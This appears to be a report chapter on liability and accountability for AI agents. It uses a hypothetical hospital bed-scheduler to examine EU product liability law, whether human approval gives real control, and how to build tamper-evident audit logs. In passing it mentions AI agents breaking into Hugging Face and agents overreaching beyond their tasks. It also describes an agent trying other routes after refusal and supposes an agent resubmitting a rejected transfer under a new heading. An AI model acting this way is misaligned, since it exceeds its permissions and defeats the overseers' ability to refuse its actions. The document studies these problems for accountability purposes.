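Strict liability is a legal duty to pay for harm even when no one has proved fault. European law has imposed it on manufacturers of defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) establishes that it does, whether the software runs on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and that the company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

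If the hospital were in an EU country, the family could claim compensation from the scheduler's vendor by proving that the scheduler was defective and that the defect harmed the patient. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test concerns the scheduler rather than the people who built it, so the vendor could be liable even if it had hired the best engineers available and tested for a year.

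The rules for products with several makers would also help the family. If the vendor sold all four agents as one system, it would be liable for a defect in any of them. The company that made the faulty agent would be jointly and severally liable with the vendor, so the family could claim the full amount from either. The vendor could not reduce what it owed the family by showing that the duty manager had approved the transfer carelessly, because a third party's contribution does not lower the manufacturer's liability. The vendor also could not use its contract with the hospital to exclude its liability to the family.

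The family is in a worse position if the hospital bought the agents separately and connected them itself. Each vendor should have allowed for the foreseeable effects of other products on its agent, but none of them is responsible for the whole system. If each agent is acceptably safe and the danger comes from a combination that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no defective product. The hospital would count as a manufacturer only in certain cases, for example if it had developed an agent for its own use. Otherwise the family would have to sue it under ordinary negligence rules.

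### Evidence the family does not have

A family cannot normally prove that a scheduler is defective without information that only the vendor has. Under Article 9 of the Directive, claimants whose facts and evidence make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an understandable form. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the articles, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it has. A vendor might therefore have to produce a readable history of the scheduler's rules instead of several million lines of log files. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

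Article 10 requires the court to presume that the scheduler was defective if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence. The court must also presume a defect if the family shows that the scheduler broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Under the recitals, lacking a logging function breaches a safety rule if the law required that function, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems. If the family establishes a defect and such defects typically cause deaths of this kind, the court must presume that the defect caused the death.

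The presumption most relevant to opaque AI applies when the family faces "excessive difficulties" in proving its case, particularly because the technology is complex. The family then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the death. According to the recitals, the family need not explain how the AI system works, or even why the system's features make causation hard to prove. Evidence that the scheduler had moved several other patients against the hospital's criteria that month might be enough.

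The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce records showing that the patient met every criterion for transfer and that staff following the old procedure would have done the same. A careful vendor therefore benefits from keeping good records. Without them, uncertainty that would once have defeated the family's claim may now count against the vendor.

The duty to disclose is of limited help because it covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the vendor never stored old versions of the scheduler's rules, it isn't withholding them, so the family would have to rely on one of the other presumptions. The hospital may also hold some of the most useful evidence, such as the record of what the manager saw. If the family sues only the vendor, the hospital is a third party, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

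The "excessive difficulties" rule will also help claimants more in some countries than in others. The recitals explain that national courts often require a high degree of probability, so proving that something is likely should be much easier. In countries such as Ireland, where civil claimants already need to prove only that something is more likely than not, it is less clear how much the rule adds. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of the test, although the Directive does not expressly allow countries to change it.

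### Products that change after sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence could otherwise protect the maker of a scheduler that developed a dangerous rule six months after the hospital bought it. The Directive removes the defence for defects caused by software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. The recitals specifically include machine-learning algorithms and state that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

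Changes made after sale can legally create a new product. Under the recitals, an AI system that is substantially modified by continuous learning counts as placed on the market on the day of the change. The Directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones, so a scheduler from 2025 that changed enough after that date might come under the new rules. But where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and the manufacturer did not foresee it in the original risk assessment. A vendor that wrote in its risk assessment that the scheduler would revise its own rules could argue that no substantial change had occurred.

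The vendor's best remaining defence is probably that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available while the vendor controlled the product, not what its own engineers knew. The defence depends largely on how a court describes the defect. If the defect was the particular rule that moved the patient, it may have been undiscoverable until the night it appeared. But a court could instead say the defect was letting a scheduler adopt new rules for intensive care without a safety check, which any competent engineer could have discovered before sale. Matthias and Thompson disagreed about blame on the same point, whether to consider the particular error or the type of error. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the broader description, under which the defence would rarely succeed for systems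 that learn.

Countries can also restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

All 27 member states have to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many seemed likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delay matters to victims because a directive does not directly bind private companies.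 Until a country passes its own law, a family there would mostly have to rely on the old rules, which judges would interpret in line with the Directive as far as they could.

### Harms that fall outside

The Directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It also covers financial losses that follow from one of these harms, such as the income a family loses when a parent dies, but it excludes purely financial losses. Moffatt would have had no claim under it, because the price of two full-fare plane tickets is a purely financial loss.

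This is a large exclusion, because many AI agents deal mainly with money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it empties their account. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves either. Only individuals can claim, so a business whose systems an agent has damaged must rely on other laws.

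Even for a death, the family has to show that something was probably wrong with the product. Suppose the scheduler makes fewer mistakes than experienced staff and saves several lives a year, but its choice on this night turns out badly. The public may not be entitled to expect anything safer, in which case the scheduler is not defective and the family gets nothing under the Directive, however complete the evidence. If the patient was likely to die wherever they were, the family may also fail to prove causation. And a successful claim yields nothing if the vendor has no money. The Directive lets countries set up compensation funds for such cases, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

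A second law would have covered some of what the Directive leaves out. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. Victims would still have had to prove that someone had breached a duty of care, but courts could then have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, which is often the hardest part to prove. In the hospital case, the family might have shown that the hospital ignored the vendor's instructions on supervising the scheduler, leaving the hospital to prove that this made no difference.

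The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed in the European Parliament over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

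Neither comparison fits well. The new Directive already covers AI that injures people the way an exploding charger does, while the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI and gives victims no right to compensation. The disagreement is about harms that fall between the two laws, such as financial loss, and harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects the renewed interest in this idea to recent incidents involving AI agents. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

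### Treating agents like animals

Animals act on their own, cannot be sued and sometimes hurt people, so English law had to decide long ago who pays for harm that no person chose. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, was strictly liable for the harm it did, while the keeper of a tame animal, such as a dog, was strictly liable only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a well-trained circus elephant took fright at a small dog and injured two people. The circus had to pay because the law classed elephants as wild, even though this one was normally gentle. The Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules with a similar division between dangerous species and others.

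A 2026 proposal from Harvard would classify AI agents in a comparable way. This is attractive because a court would not have to explain what the agent did. If schedulers that rewrite their own rules belonged to the dangerous class, the hospital would have to pay for a death that its scheduler caused, whatever its board knew. If they belonged to the other class, the family would need evidence that this scheduler had behaved dangerously before and that the hospital knew. Requiring proof that the hospital knew gives hospitals a reason not to look too closely at near misses, unless the law also penalises failing to look.

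The comparison with animals is weakest on who should pay. A dog's keeper has far more influence over it than the breeder who sold it. But a software vendor may be able to change the scheduler overnight in every hospital that uses it, while the hospital can do little except switch it off. An elephant also stays in the same class, whereas an update could move an agent from one class to the other without the hospital noticing.

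### Does paying make anyone more careful?

A company that has to pay for harm regardless of fault still has a reason to prevent it. Suppose that retesting the scheduler after every rule change would cost the vendor £200,000 a year and prevent one death every five years, and that each death costs the vendor £1.5 million in compensation. Retesting would save an average of £300,000 a year in compensation, so it is worth doing even if no court ever asks whether the vendor was careful. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability can have an advantage over negligence. A company liable only for negligence pays when it falls below the required standard of care. A strictly liable company also pays for accidents that happen despite its care, so it has a reason to consider whether the activity is worth the risk at all.

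The incentive weakens when the amount the vendor pays depends less on how careful it is. If the vendor's contract limits its share of any compensation to a third, retesting saves it only £100,000 a year and is no longer worth the cost. If its insurer charges every scheduler company the same premium, retesting saves it nothing until the insurer notices. And if courts often presume that the scheduler caused deaths it had nothing to do with, making the scheduler safer will reduce the compensation the vendor pays by less than it should.

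A negligence judgment also contains information that a strict liability judgment may not, because the court has to say what the vendor should have done, which other vendors can then copy. If a court instead presumes a defect because the evidence was too complex, it can order payment without learning how to build a better scheduler. Deterrence therefore doesn't require identifying the decision that caused a particular death, but it works better if insurers and courts can tell careful companies from careless ones.

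### Whether money is enough

New Zealand's law goes further than any of these rules. Since 1974 a public scheme, funded by levies and taxes, has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return people have given up most of their rights to sue for damages. The scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment, and its definition of treatment includes the administrative systems that support treatment, so it could probably cover a death caused by the scheduler. The family would not have to identify a defendant or prove a defect, but they would still have to show that the treatment, rather than the patient's illness, caused the death.

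Some injured patients want more than compensation. In New Zealand, they complain to an independent Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate but does not award compensation. Marie Bismark and colleagues (2006) studied what injured patients and their families asked for in these complaints. Many wanted a better explanation of what had happened or changes that would protect other patients, and far fewer wanted the doctor or nurse punished.

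The study cannot show how much money matters to people who have not received any, since compensation was available through the scheme. Also, only a minority of injured people complain. But the study suggests, as the English surveys of patients did, that compensation leaves other demands unmet. In New Zealand, the family in the hospital case could receive its money without anyone opening the scheduler's records. It would still have to ask the commissioner why the patient was on the list, and the commissioner would need those records to answer.

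## Human approval with and without real control

If the family asks why the patient left intensive care, the hospital can truthfully say that a person approved the transfer. Many institutions plan to rely on answers like this. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American plans for using AI in government and argues that it deserves much closer scrutiny.

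The duty manager's click is a human decision point under step 3 of the pessimistic argument, because the patient would have stayed where they were if the manager had pressed "reject". The click would still count if the manager had been shown a blank screen and given one second to decide. The record would then name the person who approved the transfer, even though nobody had control over it.

### Four tests

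A person has real control over a decision when they have the information to tell a good proposal from a bad one, the time to use it, the authority to refuse, and a workable alternative. Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. A manager with a free hour, full authority and spare beds cannot protect a patient if the screen shows only a name and a green tick. Complete medical notes don't help a manager who has seven seconds to read them. A junior manager may see that a transfer is dangerous but be unable to stop it without permission from a director who is asleep. A manager with the authority to refuse a transfer may have no bed for the next emergency patient if this one stays.

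An inspector can use the tests to check for knowledge and control, the two conditions for fair blame, before anyone is hurt. The inspector can look at the screen, divide the length of the shift by the number of approvals to find the average time available for each, ask who can overrule a rejection, and find out what happened the last time someone refused.

Passing the information test takes more than adding explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. AI tools that explained their reasoning could lead people to worse decisions than tools that only gave a recommendation. People may also avoid looking at the explanations. Alex Chan had participants decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of who would default, and they avoided examining the AI's rationale if it caused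 them moral discomfort (*When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges*, 2026). The duty manager therefore needs to see the signs that a patient is too ill to move, as well as the planning agent's case for moving them.

Approvers need authority over the software as well as over colleagues. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. If the planning agent resubmits a rejected transfer in the next batch under a different heading, the manager's rejection has only delayed the transfer.

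These tests don't necessarily excuse a manager who had no time to check, since the manager may be at fault for not asking for more time when they could have, or for certifying that they had read every file. The tests also apply to whoever decided how many transfers one manager should approve in an hour, who probably had weeks to think about it.

### Five transfers an hour, or 500

Suppose the manager has five transfers to review in an hour. Twelve minutes each is enough to read the notes and phone the ward. The screen shows the patient's latest observations, the manager can reject a transfer without asking anyone, and the hospital keeps a staffed bed free for when that happens. This manager passes all four tests. If they approve a transfer despite clear evidence against it in the notes, the family can fairly blame them.

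A light workload does not by itself give the manager real control. If the spare bed is full and no nearby hospital will take a patient, the manager has 12 minutes to choose which of two people to put at risk. The manager is responsible for choosing carefully but not for the shortage of beds.

Suppose that a regional health service installs the same agents in every hospital and has one manager approve every move between wards. At 500 transfers an hour, the manager has about seven seconds for each. They could spend five minutes on each of ten worrying cases, but that would leave just over a second for each of the other 490. Even if the notes are one click away, the manager has no time to open them and in practice sees only the checking agent's verdict. They could reject the whole batch, but that would stop bed moves across the region. The manager therefore has the formal authority to refuse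 transfers but can seldom use it.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Even expert reviewers can miss many of an AI system's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of the largest.

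Suppose the regional manager did equally well, and ten of the 500 transfers were unsafe. The manager would stop about four of the unsafe transfers and also question 49 safe ones. Following up all 53 at five minutes each would take almost four and a half hours. If the manager reviewed only five transfers an hour, a false alarm would come up about once every two hours and would be easy to look into. Rating a teaching video is very different from judging whether a patient can leave intensive care, so the manager's real figures could be better or worse. But following up false alarms would still be a problem unless there were far fewer of them.

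Small changes in presentation also affect how carefully people check. Researchers at the consultancy BCG gave about 1,200 managers and executives 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when they thought of the AI as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

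People who use coding agents face something like the regional manager's workload, because the agents ask permission for many small actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the users had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often approval prevents harm.

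Letting people set rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people who wrote standing rules for an agent blocked fewer actions that went beyond its task than people using an ordinary human-in-the-loop design. In the group with standing rules, users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. These figures leave out the actions users refused, so they don't show how often users approved overreach when asked.

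Approving without reading isn't always careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. They may have stopped reading routine requests to watch for trouble instead. A regional manager could work the same way, letting most transfers through and intervening when a ward reports a problem. This is risky when mistakes are hard to reverse. Data & Society (2026) points out that agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread quickly.

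### The moral crumple zone and the crash in Tempe

Elish took the name "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology at that person's expense. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and many accounts blamed human error.

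The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a harder case, because the operator clearly did something wrong. Uber was testing a self-driving car with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her by braking. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard if that would only lessen the impact, and relied on the operator to act instead. Vasquez was streaming a television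 show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

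The human factors website Visual Expert criticised the NTSB for naming Vasquez as the probable cause after finding so much wrong at Uber. The NTSB doesn't assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages, but people can easily read "probable cause" as a verdict. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported, however, that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

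Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, before anyone had established who was at fault.

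Vasquez seems to pass the four tests. She could have seen the road, she needed nobody's permission to brake, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so it is fair to blame her in part. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber was in a much better position to prevent than its operators were. When a job consists of watching for something that almost never happens, the time test must account for how long a person can keep paying attention. This only partly excuses Vasquez, because she was watching television, which goes well beyond letting her mind wander. She was a crumple zone in that the criminal law put all the blame on her, although Uber had removed several protections that would have made her lapse less dangerous.

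### Explaining decisions that a machine made

Some workers cannot reject a machine's decision but still have to answer for it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. The doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. The bank staff used systems that approved or refused loans automatically, and then had to explain the results to customers. Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record". One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another could not explain why only one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan.

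In the management group, staff could formally reject the system's recommendation, but doing so was hard. A recruiting director said that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". The authority to refuse gives staff less control if they must justify a refusal to the whole team but can approve without explanation. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. Each kind of system also came almost entirely from one sector, so it is hard to separate the effect of the AI from the habits of hospitals or banks.

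Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, followed similar workers for longer. In three field studies, they observed a German bank for about 31 days between 2019 and 2025, a plant-breeding company for about 170 days and the recruitment department of a consumer goods company for about 180. At the bank they also spoke to 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. The bank had handed its loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. Consultants entered the customer's details and clicked a button. If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons that often made no sense to the consultants.

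Many consultants hid the page and made up their own reasons. One said it was convenient to cite new income thresholds caused by inflation, and asked, "How should the customer know?" Another told a customer with no outstanding debts that the problem was a bad credit history, and insisted on it even though the customer was baffled. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), by the same researchers, adds that some customers noticed the confusion and took their business elsewhere.

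The seed sorters at the plant-breeding company also gave vague explanations at first, such as references to a seed's colour. But they dealt with the same supply chain managers every day, and the managers kept questioning them. Over time the sorters began to use the AI's outputs openly in these conversations. Mayer and colleagues think the bank was different because its customers came in once or twice over several years and tended to assume that the consultant knew best.

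The bank case is evidence against step 3, since someone answered to the customer for a decision no person had made. It also suggests that answering for a decision in this way can be nearly worthless. A consultant could fairly be blamed for inventing the reason for the refusal, but not for the refusal itself. A grieving family is more like the bank's customers than like the supply chain managers. They may meet the duty manager only once, and a manager who doesn't know why the scheduler chose this patient will be under pressure to say something that sounds medical.

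### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. If the hospital's agents fall into that category, the duty manager must be able to understand their capabilities and limits, notice when they behave abnormally and interpret their output correctly. The manager must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watchlist, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

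These duties cover information and authority fairly well, but neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have or what they should be able to do with a patient after reversing a transfer. A regional health service could buy well-designed software, train its manager thoroughly, install a stop button and still send the manager 500 transfers an hour. The wording allows a regulator to argue that such oversight is not effective and that the manager lacks the necessary support, but the argument might not succeed.

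Article 14 also expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may do little to reduce it. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that greater proficiency with AI does not reliably reduce the bias. In one study of software that helps doctors make decisions, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than novices or experts did. Making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce the bias.

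### Whether to name a human for every decision

In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore argued that engineers can call a system autonomous even if it has no independent moral or legal standing, and that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, saying that such governance would not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous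 decision makers might be fine except where the stakes are high.

Part of this disagreement may be about words. A hospital can treat the scheduler as a decision maker by testing its choices and limiting its permissions, without expecting it to answer to the family. The more practical dispute is about what to do next. The article presenting the panel's views recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system, including the developers and the organisation that deploys it. Writing a name on a form is much easier than governing the whole system. If an organisation only does the former, the named person is likely to be someone like the duty manager.

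The best argument for naming a responsible person is that it gives them a reason to demand control in advance. A doctor who learns that she will answer for every transfer in the region has a strong reason to ask how many there will be, what she will see, and what happens if she says no. She can refuse the role until the answers are acceptable. Without a named owner, all the staff may notice that the workload is unmanageable and assume that someone else is dealing with it. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers behind the BCG experiment, told Fortune (2026) that a person has to be responsible for the process because nobody can fire an AI or give it a performance review. The findings on automation bias also support naming someone, since people who expected to answer for their accuracy relied on the machine less.

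The argument fails if the named person cannot refuse. A duty manager who would lose their job by turning down the role has an incentive to demand control but no power to obtain it. Naming them after the agents are running is worse, because the hospital has by then fixed the staffing and the screen layout. The owner should therefore be someone who can change the workload, such as the medical director, and who accepts the role before the hospital switches the agents on. It makes more sense for that person to own the transfer process than each individual decision, because no one could really make 500 decisions an hour.

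An owner with that much power can also find out whether the approvals are real. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and not assigning reviews to people who benefit when the output is approved. The medical director could add a few fictitious patients, all plainly too ill to move, to each night's batch and have the software remove them before instructions reach the porters. If the manager keeps approving them, the director knows that the workload is too high or the screen shows too little, and can no longer claim to have believed that a human was checking.

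## What an audit trail must record

The medical director could use planted patients to learn whether the manager usually checks transfers, but a family that wants to know what happened to a real patient on a particular night needs a record made at the time. People use several names for such records, and the names mean different things.

### Five words that people mix up

A system is transparent if outsiders can see what it consists of. If the scheduler's vendor published the whole program, including the millions of numbers it learned in training, the scheduler would be transparent. But it would not be explainable, because nobody could work out from those numbers why it moved the patient.

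Explainability means that someone can give understandable reasons for an output. The manager's screen might have stated that the patient had been stable for twelve hours. Anyone can understand that reason, but if nobody stored the readings or the rule behind it, investigators cannot trace the decision back to them.

Now suppose the hospital stored everything, in 11 million lines of log files. Its engineers can trace each step back from the porters' instruction, but a coroner cannot read the log, so the decision is traceable but the record is not legible. A patient investigator might condense the log into four pages that the coroner can read. But if the vendor has since overwritten that night's rules, nobody can rerun the scheduler to check that it makes the same choice, so the decision is not reproducible. If the vendor had kept the rules but reran the scheduler only in its own laboratory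 and showed nobody the results, the decision would be reproducible but not transparent.

A family mainly needs a record it can understand, while an engineer looking for the fault would rather have one that makes it possible to reproduce what the system did. Demands for transparency often lead to publishing the program, which helps neither of them much.

### Judging a system without reading its mechanism

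Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that calling software an unreadable black box overlooks the human choices behind it. Somebody chose its purpose, set its requirements, preferred its design to others and decided that it was good enough to use. A responsible organisation documents and tests those choices, and a court can examine them even if no one can explain why the software produced a particular output.

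Investigators can also study a system from outside by comparing its inputs with its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether people under arrest will be arrested again. ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people.

Under Kroll's approach, investigators at the hospital would first ask who let the scheduler rewrite its own rules, what those people tested beforehand and which alternatives they rejected. Investigators could then ask whether patients the scheduler transferred died more often than similar patients had under the old procedure. Kroll would not accept complexity as an excuse for having no answers, and calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

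This is a good reply to step 4 of the pessimistic argument where the board and the vendor are concerned, but it does not explain a particular death. Even if a scheduler is well designed and safer on average than experienced staff, the family would still not know whether this transfer was one of its mistakes. Test results also go out of date when the scheduler modifies itself, so a safety test from March is little evidence about rules it wrote in June. Kroll's answer is to keep measuring systems in use, which requires a record of what they did.

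### One entry, field by field

Suppose the scheduler wrote this entry at 02:14 on the night of the death.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | Scheduler, copy 3, proposed by the planning agent |
| Authority | Duty manager's approval of batch 88 at 02:11, valid for ward moves until 06:00 |
| Inputs | Bed forecast from 23:40; patient's observations from 01:30; checking agent's pass |
| Version | Model 6.2 with rule set 214, in force since 19:05 |
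| Action | Instruction to porters to move the patient from intensive care bed 9 to ward 4 |
| Effect | Added at 02:41 by ward staff as a linked entry: patient arrived |
| Order | Entry 4,127 |
| Completeness | Hash (a short fingerprint) of entry 4,126; running total lodged outside the hospital |

The actor field keeps an agent's actions from being mistaken for a person's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that when an agent acts on a person's behalf, the log often looks exactly as if the person had acted. In that case the hospital's log would show the duty manager personally ordering the transfer. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, would also have each entry distinguish the agent that planned an action from the agent that carried it out, and list the safety rules the software checked.

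Under *SARC*, an agent's authority cannot exceed that of anyone above it in the chain. If the duty manager may not send patients to another hospital, the scheduler may not either. The authority field lets an investigator check this.

The inputs are timestamped because the scheduler may have used old information. Here the forecast was more than two and a half hours old.

For most software, recording the version number is enough, but if a scheduler rewrites its own rules, the audit trail needs a saved copy of them. Someone other than the actor should record the effect of each action. Otherwise the log might show a successful transfer when the porters never arrived.

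A useful record also includes attempts that failed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, meets a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval the second time. A log containing only the sent email would omit the block, the rewrite and the approval. Likewise, the approval at 02:11 would look rather different if the manager had rejected the same transfer at 01:50 and the planning agent had resubmitted it. The manager's entry should include what was on the screen and how long it was open, since nobody can apply the four tests of real control without those facts.

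A single missing field can make a question unanswerable. Nian and colleagues allow three answers to whether an action followed a rule: yes, no and undecidable. Suppose the hospital forbids transfers based on observations more than an hour old. The entry above passes because the observations were 44 minutes old. If the log had not recorded the time of the observations, the answer would be undecidable, no matter how many other events the log contained.

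### Making changes visible

The hospital or a vendor might want to rewrite an entry after the death. Three techniques that use hashes make this easy to detect. A computer calculates a hash from a document. Changing one digit of the document produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second document with the same hash.

A digital signature shows which key-holder signed an entry:

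1. The scheduler has a private key, which is a secret number, and the hospital publishes a matching public key.
2. The scheduler calculates the entry's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature.
3. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the entry. If someone has changed 02:14 to 02:40, the check fails.

A hash chain protects the order of the entries. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering entry 4,126 produces a mismatch in entry 4,127. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash and, with the signing keys, sign the new entries. The hospital should send the latest hash to an outside body, such as a regulator, perhaps every hour. After that, nobody can alter or remove the earlier entries without detection.

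A Merkle tree lets the hospital prove to a family that the entry about their relative belongs to the record without showing them other patients' entries. If the record has eight entries, the computer hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then a single hash called the root, which the hospital sends to the regulator. To prove that entry 5 is genuine, the hospital gives the family that entry and three hashes: one for entry 6, one covering entries 7 and 8, and one covering entries 1 to 4. The family's expert uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the regulator's copy. For a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

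Du and Chen, whose tool replays incidents, list four ways to attack a record: forging entries, deleting them, reordering them, and showing different versions to different people. Forged entries do not change the tool's verdict, because they fail verification. When entries are deleted, the tool reports a wider range of possible answers. Protections against tampering have to be in place from the start. Nian and colleagues point out that a hospital that signs its log the morning after a death can show that nobody changed it after the signing, but not that nobody changed it during the night.

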